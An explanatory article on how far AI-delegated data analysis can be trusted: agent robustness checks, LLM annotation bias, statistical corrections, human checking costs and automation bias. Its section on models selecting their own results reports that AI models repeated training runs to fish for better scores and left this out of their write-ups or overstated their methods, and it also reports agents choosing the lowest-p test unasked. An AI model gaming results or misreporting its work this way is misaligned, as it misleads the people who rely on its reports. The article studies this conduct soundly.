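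Their procedure runs the agent many times on the real data and many times on shuffled copies. It also makes small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic labels or opening the request with a strong opinion. The agent answers the question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). A "yes" has to pass two checks:

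- The average answer on the real data must be reliably above 50.
- The answers on real and shuffled data must overlap by less than 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that the two sets of answers look the same.

Rewolinski and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets, running it 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled copies for each. They report that a positive conclusion was not well supported for six of the datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average answer on the real data was "no", so the typical run did not mislead anyone. But the agent answered "yes" in at least some runs on all 11 datasets, so a user who ran it only once could have been misled.

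The sixth case, a question about student–teacher ratios in schools, is more worrying. The agent leaned towards "yes", with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped with those on shuffled data by 0.28. On a question about mortgages, the average was slightly lower, at 53.5, but the overlap was only 0.10. Someone who looked only at the agent's answers would have trusted the school result more, even though it was harder to distinguish from the results on shuffled data.

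Rewolinski and colleagues identified two reasons in the transcripts why an agent would find a strong relationship in shuffled data. Sometimes the agent misunderstood statistical significance. At other times it tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value, although nobody had asked it to find support.

Asking for a confidence level doesn't reliably show which conclusions to trust. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only moderately with the actual frequency (0.34, where 1 is perfect), and barely at all on shuffled data (0.18), where a warning would have been most useful.

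Human analysts are not clearly more consistent. When three data scientists scored the 29 original football reports on the same scale, 76% came out as "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs, and the human scores were more widely spread. That comparison covers only one famous dataset, and the model may have seen it and the other ten in training.

The main drawback of the checks is the number of runs they require. For most datasets the classification settled within five runs on the real data, but the three closest cases needed far more. Users can't know in advance whether their dataset is a close case.

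### Cheap selection or visible uncertainty?

These results can be read in two ways, both of which start from how little an extra analysis now costs. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 on 450 agent runs, or about $3.50 each.

The pessimistic reading is that models make selective reporting cheap. A dishonest researcher could always try 20 analyses and publish the one that worked, but this took weeks and co-authors would know about it. With a model, it costs about $70. If there is no real effect and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the researcher can raise it by telling the model what to look for. Honest people can do something similar by asking for changes until the result looks right and then stopping.

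On an optimistic reading, a single analysis by a careful person was never as reliable as it looked. The reader of a published paper sees one way of analysing the data and can't tell whether others would give the same result. Human many-analyst studies can show whether they do, but these studies are rare because they need dozens of teams, and the disagreements are hard to explain afterwards. In one with 73 teams, the analytical choices that the organisers had identified explained less than 3% of the variation, according to Balaji and colleagues. By contrast, agents leave complete code and can repeat an analysis with one choice changed.

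Gao and Xiao tried to put this into practice. They had one agent list the choices open to the analysts of a published study, a second reject the invalid ones, a third run the remaining combinations and a fourth check the code. They applied this to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. All ten original results could be reproduced. The direction of the effect usually stayed the same under other valid choices, but the effect often lost statistical significance. In two papers, no valid alternative gave a significant result in the published direction. In five, the paper's own data did not support a published claim that the result was robust in some respect.

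Those figures need some caution because Gao and Xiao chose some of the papers deliberately, let an agent decide which alternatives were valid, and set a strict test. They warn against treating the results as verdicts on the papers. The reviewing agents also caught serious mistakes in the other agents' code, including an invalid procedure labelled as a randomisation test, which would have produced plausible numbers. They may have missed others.

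The range of results from multiple AI analyses can also understate the uncertainty. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the data, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. None tried the approach based on relative changes that 58% of teams in the human study had used. Using models from several companies should help, except with blind spots that the models share.

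Which reading is right depends mostly on how the published results are chosen. A researcher who fixes the number of runs in advance and reports all of them gives readers more information than a single human analysis would. If she runs the same agents and reports only the best result, readers have less reason to believe her than before. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the exact prompts alongside the data and code, and to show the full range of results. That would help, but readers can't tell from a published prompt which runs the researcher discarded.

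Agents may also be more useful for checking results than for producing them, but this use calls for caution too. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, reported that when teams assessed whether results in quantitative social science can be reproduced, those assisted by AI did better than those led by AI, but not better than those without it.

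### When the model selects its own results

So far the user has done the selecting, but models can also do it themselves and leave it out of the report. The research group Epoch AI found this when it asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method for training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, and the aim was to match the gains from a recent method invented by humans that neither model had seen.

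Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and it apparently did so by reusing earlier ideas. Fable's method gave no real improvement. But both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a method does nothing and scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

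The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but the effect on someone relying on the report is the same.

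Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Newer models' write-ups had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it seems to have memorised from its training data. Its write-up never named that method. Claude Fable 5.1 said its main innovation was a change that had contributed little to its score.

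This is one test with a handful of runs, on a task that was probably too hard for the models, and there is more reason to exaggerate after a failure than after a success. It still bears directly on delegated data analysis, because the first two write-ups misled by omission, though their statements were not exactly false. Checking every sentence against the reported results would have found little wrong. Owen and Bye discovered the problem by examining the work behind the write-ups.

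Older systems overstated their results in ways that were easier to spot. *The AI Scientist*, an early system that ran experiments and wrote them up as papers, once described a change in a score from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", even though lower scores were better. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) gives this example and notes that the main figures in the generated paper exactly matched the experimental logs. A careful reader could have caught the mistake from the generated paper alone, because both numbers were printed next to the claim. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, so its readers had no way to spot the problem from the text.

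## Can you trust statistics computed from text that a model has labelled?

A computer can count red cards and stock trades directly, but somebody has to label text first. A social scientist might have a model mark 100,000 posts as hostile or not hostile, then test whether hostility rose after an election. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on this kind of annotation and found that 85 recommended using models, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 disregarded validation.

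Researchers who do validate the labels usually have people label a few hundred of the texts and report how often the model agreed. Even if it agreed on 90%, the remaining mistakes often don't average out over thousands of texts.

### How 90% accuracy can produce a false result

Suppose the insomnia researcher collects 10,000 posts from a sleep forum, half by people who take sleeping pills and half by people who don't. She wants to know whether pill users complain more often of daytime drowsiness. In truth, 25% of the posts in each group contain such a complaint. But pill users often quote the warnings on the packet, and the model sometimes mistakes a quoted warning for a complaint.

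| | Pill users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Real complaints | 1,250 (25%) | 1,250 (25%) |
| False positives | 400 | 250 |
| False negatives | 100 | 250 |
| Posts labelled as complaints | 1,550 (31%) | 1,250 (25%) |
| Correct labels | 90% | 90% |

The model is 90% accurate in both groups, but its labels show a six-point difference between the groups that doesn't exist. The p-value for this difference is below one in a billion. Collecting more posts would make the false difference look more certain, because the margin of error would shrink while the difference stayed the same.

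Mistakes unrelated to the groups do less harm, but they still distort the result. If the true rates were 40% and 20%, and the model flipped a random 10% of labels in each group, the measured rates would be 42% and 26%. The difference would shrink from 20 points to 16.

A less accurate labeller can give a better estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated notes for 10,000 patients in which a new antibiotic multiplied the odds of a side effect by 2.7, and compared three imaginary labellers.

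| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated odds ratio (truth: 2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 1.9 |
| Misses side effects mainly in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| Misses side effects mainly in patients on the older drug | 93.8% | 4.2 |

The usual margins of error assume that the labels are right, so they don't account for labelling errors. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

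Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with eight openly available models in place of the human labellers. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, whose essays human graders had scored. The scores from all eight models showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not produce the estimate closest to the human one.

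The second study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original answer was yes. Some models agreed, but two of the eight gave the opposite answer. Those two weren't necessarily wrong, since the original labels came from crowdworkers, and the labellers disagreed with each other on 29% to 66% of the news items. Deciding whether a report attributes something to "officials" may be too vague a task to have one right answer. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that because models err in different directions, a researcher who switches models partway through a project could reverse the conclusion without changing the analysis.

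### The LLM hacking study

Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using at least five versions of the prompt for each task, and collected 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One such hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran every test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction. They call any such wrong conclusion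 "LLM hacking", even if nobody intended it.

| | Overall risk | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. For GPT-4o, it is the average of 26% (false effects) and 36% (missed or reversed effects). Labels from the strongest models therefore led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models in about 50%, which is hardly better than labelling at random.

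Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the p-value is 0.06 with the human labels and 0.04 with the model's, the result counts as a false effect, although the two results are nearly identical. Close to the 0.05 threshold, the rate of false effects approached 70%. But the models also made many errors far from the threshold, and even when they correctly detected an effect, they usually got its size wrong. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's correctly detected effects were within 10% of the size calculated from the human labels. Baumann and colleagues had also removed the texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the labelling was probably easier than it would be in a new project.

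Higher accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't eliminate it. One combination of model and prompt had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93% on a task and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The sleep forum example shows how this can happen, because a few mistakes can badly distort a comparison between groups if most of them fall in one group. Tasks that people found easy weren't reliably safer either, since agreement among the human annotators showed no significant relationship with the risk.

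The risk also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. A researcher therefore can't assume the average applies to her own task.

### Choosing the model that gives the right answer

A researcher who wants a particular result can often get it simply by changing the model or prompt. By choosing from their combinations of model and prompt separately for each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues could create a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse 68.3% of them.

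These figures partly reflect the number of attempts, since 18 models with five prompts each give 90 chances per hypothesis. But with only the seven best models, a choice few reviewers would question, a researcher could still find a false effect for 69.7% of the hypotheses and miss a real one for 68.1%. Rerunning the published prompt on the same model might well give the same result, so it wouldn't reveal that the researcher had chosen them for that result.

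Scientists usually guard against this through preregistration, publishing their method before they collect the data. That works poorly here, because a researcher can run the model privately first and then preregister whichever prompt gave the result she wanted. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that she preregister her prompts and settings, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the period they studied, the average wait for such a model would have been about two weeks.

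They tested the idea on two questions where no real effect existed. In one, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and any prompt that picked the second day at least 53% of the time counted as a false effect. Of 44 false effects, 32 (73%) disappeared with the next model. Luck probably explains much of this. With only 100 pairs of diaries, a fair coin would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so 69% of lucky results would disappear anyway. The procedure is still useful, because lucky results are what a dishonest researcher selects. But it doesn't correct errors that every model makes, such as mistaking quoted warnings for complaints.

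### Newer models

The models in the hacking study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Thomas and colleagues tested 20 models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Their other question was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, and the answer is presumably none. Across 11 set-ups, the five newest models never labelled more than 2% of the reviews as AI-written. Small changes in procedure could still matter for slightly older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes when given the reviews one at a time, but wrongly labelled 11% to 13% of them when given batches of ten.

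In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on a task closer to real research. They used one dataset, of online comments, to compare the amount of hate speech on different platforms. With uncorrected model labels, the estimated differences between platforms were typically off by 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points. Neither study repeats the 2,361 tests, so it isn't clear how far the 31% has fallen.

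### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

Researchers can remove this bias without finding a better model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that measures the model's average error on a small sample and subtracts it from the result for the whole collection. For a simple percentage, it has four steps:

1. Have the model label every text.
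2. Draw a random sample of the texts, and have people label it without seeing the model's labels.
3. On that sample, subtract the people's percentage from the model's. This is the model's average error.
4. Subtract the average error from the model's percentage for the full collection.

To write this as a formula, let f be 1 if the model labels a text positive and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the human label. With N texts in the collection and n in the sample, the corrected estimate is:

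(average of f over all N texts) − (average of f − Y over the n sampled texts)

Its variance is:

(variance of f − Y) / n + (variance of f) / N

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of that variance. If the researcher ignored the model and used only the hand labels, the variance would be (variance of Y) / n. Since N is usually large, the second term of the corrected formula is tiny. Using the model therefore reduces the margin of error if the model's errors vary less than the labels do.

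Suppose the insomnia researcher wants to know how many of 10,000 posts mention anxiety, and the model labels 31% of them positive. If she treats the labels as correct, the margin of error is only 0.9 points. She then draws 400 posts at random and has people label them. The model labels 31% of this sample positive, but the people label only 25% positive. The model has made 40 false positives (10% of the sample) and 16 false negatives (4%), so it overestimates the share by six points. Subtracting that from the original 31% gives a corrected estimate of 25%.

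The difference f − Y is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.06², or 0.1364. Dividing this by 400 and adding 0.2139 / 10,000 for the second term gives the estimate a variance of 0.00036 and a margin of about 3.7 points. The 400 hand labels alone would give 25% with a margin of 4.2 points, so adding the model's labels narrows the margin by only about half a point.

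The table compares this with a model that disagrees with people on only 2% of the sample.

| | 14% disagreement | 2% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| False positives in the sample | 40 | 4 |
| False negatives in the sample | 16 | 4 |
| Model's percentage, all 10,000 posts | 31% | 25% |
| Corrected estimate | 25% | 25% |
| Margin after correction | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Margin from the 400 hand labels alone | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
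| Hand labels needed to match the corrected margin | about 520 | about 2,730 |

With the worse model, 10,000 machine labels save her from labelling about 120 more posts by hand, compared with more than 2,300 with the better one. Delegating the labelling is worthwhile when the model is very accurate, but she still has to label some posts by hand to find out whether it is.

If the model disagreed with people on more than about 18% of these posts, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, this simple correction would give a wider margin than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels a weight, which shrinks towards zero as they become less informative. In the 14% example, the best weight is about 0.6, and it reduces the margin from 3.7 points to 3.2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of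 thumb for planning how many hand labels are needed. With this weighting, the number falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. R² is about 0.44 for the worse model in the table and 0.90 for the better one.

### From percentages to comparisons

A comparison between groups needs a separate correction for each group. In the drowsiness example, the model's average error was six points for pill users and zero for the others. If the researcher pooled both groups in her sample to calculate a single correction, she would subtract about three points from each group, and the false six-point difference would remain.

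If she instead labels 200 posts from each group by hand and corrects each group separately, the estimated difference falls to about zero, with a margin of error of 6.4 points, compared with 8.5 from the hand labels alone. This removes the false finding, but she would probably also miss a real difference of five points unless she labelled more posts by hand.

Most studies have more variables than this, such as age, year and type of medication. Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, extends the idea to regression, which estimates the relationship with each variable while holding the others constant. It corrects the individual values before the regression starts:

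corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and the other variables. R is 1 if a person has labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text is chosen for hand-labelling. If the researcher labels 400 of 10,000 posts, π is 0.04, so each hand-labelled post represents 25 posts.

Suppose g is 0.8 for a set of similar posts, but people would label only 60% of them positive. A post without a hand label keeps the value 0.8. A hand-labelled post gets 5.8 if it is positive (0.8 + 25 × 0.2) and −19.2 if it is negative (0.8 − 25 × 0.8). The average over the whole set should come to 0.6, the correct share, even though the hand-labelled posts have values far outside the range 0 to 1. The researcher then runs her regression on the corrected values. The method splits the posts into several parts and predicts each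 part from the hand labels in the others, so that a post's own label doesn't influence its prediction.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, the share of false items estimated from the labels of a model with 78% accuracy was off by nine percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. After correction with 100 hand labels, the intervals contained it 96% of the time. The method improved less on using the 100 hand labels alone, reducing the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3.

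### Are hand labels alone better?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using hand labels. With 100 hand labels and no model, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real effect showed a false one. Using the models' labels uncorrected, or replacing some of them with hand labels, raised that share to between 30% and 38%. Statistical corrections reduced false effects, in one case to the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow, but they missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected mix of model and hand labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 hand labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, at about 20%.

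Part of this trade-off is unavoidable, because an analysis based on 100 labels rarely finds anything, true or false. It is more surprising that the corrections did worse than hand labels alone, since *PPI++* reports that a well-chosen weight is "essentially never worse". A likely explanation is that the weights and predictions also have to come from the hand labels, and are poor when there are few labels.

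Wang and Li's newer results are more favourable. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, across their three models for differences in hate speech between platforms and in types of protest between years and regions.

| | Hate speech (300 hand labels) | Protests (450 hand labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 3.3 to 5.5 | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Simple subtraction | 5.7 to 6.3 | 5.2 to 5.4 |
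| Design-based supervised learning | 4.8 to 4.9 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Hand labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Simple subtraction did slightly worse than using the hand labels alone, as the formula predicts for a model with too many errors. Design-based supervised learning did better than hand labels alone on both datasets, and on a third about opinion in news articles, but reduced the error by only 7% to 18%. Wang and Li improved this method slightly by asking each model for the probability of every category instead of only the most likely label.

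For protests, the uncorrected labels had the smallest errors. Correction removes bias but adds the random variation of a small sample, so it can make the estimate worse when the bias is already small. But a researcher can't know the bias is small until she has some hand labels. She could reasonably calculate the estimate both with and without the model, since both use the same 400 posts, but she should decide beforehand which one she will report.

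### What the sample can't fix

The correction works only if the hand-labelled texts represent the rest. The first 400 posts in the file aren't representative if the forum has changed over the years, and neither are 400 posts chosen because they looked doubtful. She can include more posts from a small group, or more difficult cases, as long as every post has a known chance of selection and she weights the results accordingly. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend designing the sample around any subgroups the researcher plans to compare.

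She also shouldn't use the same 400 posts to improve her prompt. If she rewrites it until the model gets those posts right, the model will be more accurate on them than on the other 9,600, and she will subtract too little. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes it a condition of the method that the model's labels don't depend on the sample. If they do, the estimate can be wrong, whereas labels that are merely inaccurate only make it less precise. She can avoid the problem by testing her prompts on a separate set of posts.

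The correction treats human labels as the truth, but human labellers make mistakes too. If they also mistake quoted warnings for complaints, the corrected estimate will include that error, and its margin of error won't account for it. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a second layer of checking. Ordinary annotators label the sample, and an expert decides the right label for a random part of it. The method uses the expert's labels, which it assumes are right, to correct the annotators' labels, then uses those to correct the model's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

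These methods correct totals and comparisons but leave individual labels unchanged. In the anxiety example, the researcher can report 25% with a valid margin of error, but about 1,400 of the 10,000 posts still have the wrong label, and she can identify those errors only among the 400 posts that people labelled. Similarly, a random sample can estimate how many relevant documents a model has discarded without identifying them.

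## Does checking catch the errors, and what does it cost?

Statistical methods can correct a percentage, but somebody has to check the output to remove the wrong entries. If the insomnia researcher's table gives a page number for each value, she can confirm a value within a minute, but she still has to read the paper to make sure nothing was left out.

A claim without a page number can be almost as slow to check. If the summary states that the benefit lasted six months, a reader has to look through the whole paper to establish that nobody measured how long it lasted. *GenAI summaries of articles* (Bednar, 2025) compares GPT's summaries of seven articles and five books with the originals and lists 39 mistakes. One summary cited an article for remarks about phishing, which a word search would have shown in seconds that the article never mentions. Another credited an article with a warning that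 new devices may not work with outdated systems. No single search term can settle that, because an article could make the point in many ways. Bednar went back to the source more than three times for each mistake and found this slow even on familiar subjects.

### When does delegation pay?

Delegating a task is worthwhile when

time spent running the model + time spent checking + expected harm from the errors that remain

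comes to less than

time spent doing the work by hand + expected harm from the errors that remain.

The expected harm is the number of errors likely to remain multiplied by the average harm from each. The researcher can measure that harm in minutes by estimating how long she would spend to avoid one such error. Delegation is worthwhile if it saves more minutes than she would spend to avoid all the extra errors it leaves.

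The table gives an example for one paper, using invented figures. In the first column, the model reports 20 facts, each with a quotation and a page number. In the other two, it writes a free-form summary without references, and the researcher either checks the summary against the whole paper or skims it for anything odd.

| | 20 facts with quotations | Summary, fully checked | Summary, skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
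| Time by hand | 60 min | 80 min | 80 min |
| Errors left by hand | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Time running the model | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Time checking | 15 min | 75 min | 10 min |
| Errors before checking | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Errors after checking | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Time saved | 43 min | 3 min | 68 min |
| Extra errors | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Delegation pays if an error costs | under 43 min | any amount | under 34 min |

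Looking up each of the 20 facts takes 45 seconds. The lookups catch the two errors that are wrong values, but they can't reveal the other three, which are omissions. Without the quotations, she might need three minutes to find each fact in the paper. Checking would then take an hour, and she would no longer save any time.

Whether skimming the summary is enough depends on how she will use it. If she is reading for background, an error might confuse her for ten minutes, and skimming is clearly the best choice. If doctors will act on the summary, one error could do far more harm than the loss of 34 minutes. Skimming is then a poor choice, but a full check would take her nearly as long as writing the summary herself.

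### How long checking takes in practice

The 43 minutes saved in the first column are close to the 41 minutes per study that Gartlehner and colleagues measured for extraction. Studies of doctors who edit model-written drafts have found much smaller savings, or none. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts save about 20 seconds per message, but that the effort of reviewing them may offset this. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can leave doctors with more editing to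 do.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, found mixed results for longer documents. Seventeen physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing a model's draft. Editing was about a minute faster for the summaries, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. Editing took longer for the referrals.

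The time checking takes, compared with doing the task by hand, helps explain why these results differ so much from Gartlehner's. A doctor can write a short reply in a few minutes, so even a quick review takes up most of the time the draft saves. Extracting 148 items from a long paper takes a person hours, and confirming an item is usually much faster than finding it.

A model can also produce output faster than people can check it, which creates a backlog. At 15 minutes a paper, checking the model's output for all 60 insomnia papers would take 15 hours.

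### How many errors do people catch?

Checking is worthwhile only if it finds the errors, and people miss many of them. In a separate study from the audit of AI scribes, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked primary care physicians to edit the drafts before sending them. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe to use.

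In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They had no source document to check against and had to rely on what they knew, even for factual errors, so this result may not contradict the idea that omissions are harder to find.

Having the source helps. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions in a study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Fox and colleagues consider this an optimistic upper bound. If the insomnia researcher does no better, fully checking her summary leaves two of the four errors rather than one. She then saves three minutes but ends up with an extra error, a poor trade for almost any serious purpose.

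Bedi and colleagues propose software that scores each sentence for risk and flags those above a cut-off for reviewers, using separate detectors for omissions and unsupported claims. They set the cut-off with conformal risk control, a method that uses documents people have already checked to keep the average rate of a chosen kind of error below a limit. The guarantee holds only if the new documents resemble the checked ones, and it applies to the average rather than to any particular summary.

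People can also be good at finding one kind of error and poor at finding another. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department, reported in an October 2026 medRxiv preprint. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge papers written from the usual templates or drafted by a model and reviewed by a doctor. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts. The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only six of the 22 medical abbreviations that the model had expanded incorrectly (27%).

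A wrong expansion of an abbreviation is easy to accept because it is a real medical term and appears where a medical term belongs. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that judged its reviewers by how often they made changes would have considered them thorough.

The reviewers of the trial's final records found no discrepancy with serious consequences, but 58 drafts are too few to rule out a serious error in one of every 20 drafts. The doctors had also treated the children themselves, so they could recognise an invented detail from memory. The insomnia researcher can't do that with a paper that only the model has read.

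Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, and a reader can notice that without the recording, but a model's mistakes usually read smoothly. Fox and colleagues also cite a test in which 12 radiologists looked for words missing from reports. They found 62% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. The reports contained enough clues to reveal the missing words, but a summary usually doesn't contain enough to reveal what it left out.

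### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It is partly a reasonable habit that people take too far. If the first 40 entries in a table are all correct, most people will check the 41st less carefully. A model that gets 98% of entries right will get the first 40 all correct in nearly half of cases.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They would therefore have done better without the model in those cases. The training may have reduced the loss somewhat, but it didn't prevent it.

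Teaching people to question their own thinking may not solve the problem either. Amoei and colleagues mention a 2014 trial that taught medical students cognitive forcing, which means stopping to consider alternatives before committing to an answer. The training did not reduce their diagnostic errors. The trial predates language models and tested reasoning in general, so it is only indirect evidence about automation bias.

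Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that an independent clinician settle any disagreement. This makes sense because a person who has already written "24 minutes" will notice when the model's table has 11. But their proposed framework hasn't been tested in a working hospital. It also requires people to do the task themselves, which removes the saving on every case they check this way.

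They argue for it on the grounds that a second check helps only when the two parties make different mistakes. In their invented audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). Instead, both are wrong in 15, so about twice as many errors escape as one would expect from their separate accuracy figures.

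Mistakes often coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of the same program and found that they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Among the insomnia papers, a badly labelled table could mislead both the model and the person checking its work.

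Models can defer to people too. In one trial described by Amoei and colleagues, a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. There were only 58 cases, and the analysis was post hoc. Still, a researcher who wants a second opinion on her own table would probably do better to ask the model to extract the data afresh than to paste in the table and ask whether it is right.

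### Errors that reached the client

Sometimes nobody does even the easy checks. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte's Australian firm would refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report on automated welfare penalties. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. A university researcher noticed the false references after publication, and a corrected version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, but nobody did so before publication, so this case doesn't show how well checking works.

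It is hard to know how common such cases are. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams. 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Many were guessing, since the most common answer was "probably, but no one noticed". The headline overgeneralises by presenting individual users' suspicions as something most firms have done.

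In the same survey, 85% spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated material before it went to a client. Junior staff were more likely than senior staff to say that AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations (43% compared with 29%). Macabacus would benefit from demand for better checking tools, and its users may not be typical of the industry.

### Can a second model find what is missing?

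A second model may not catch the omissions that people miss, because models are much worse at detecting missing information than incorrect information. It does have some advantages over human checkers, who are slow and miss half of the omissions, because it doesn't get tired and can read the whole source every time.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no judgement. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from a document, gave a model both the original and the shortened copy, and asked it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The table gives F1 scores for five of the models. The first three used extra reasoning before answering.

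| | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 95% | 31% |
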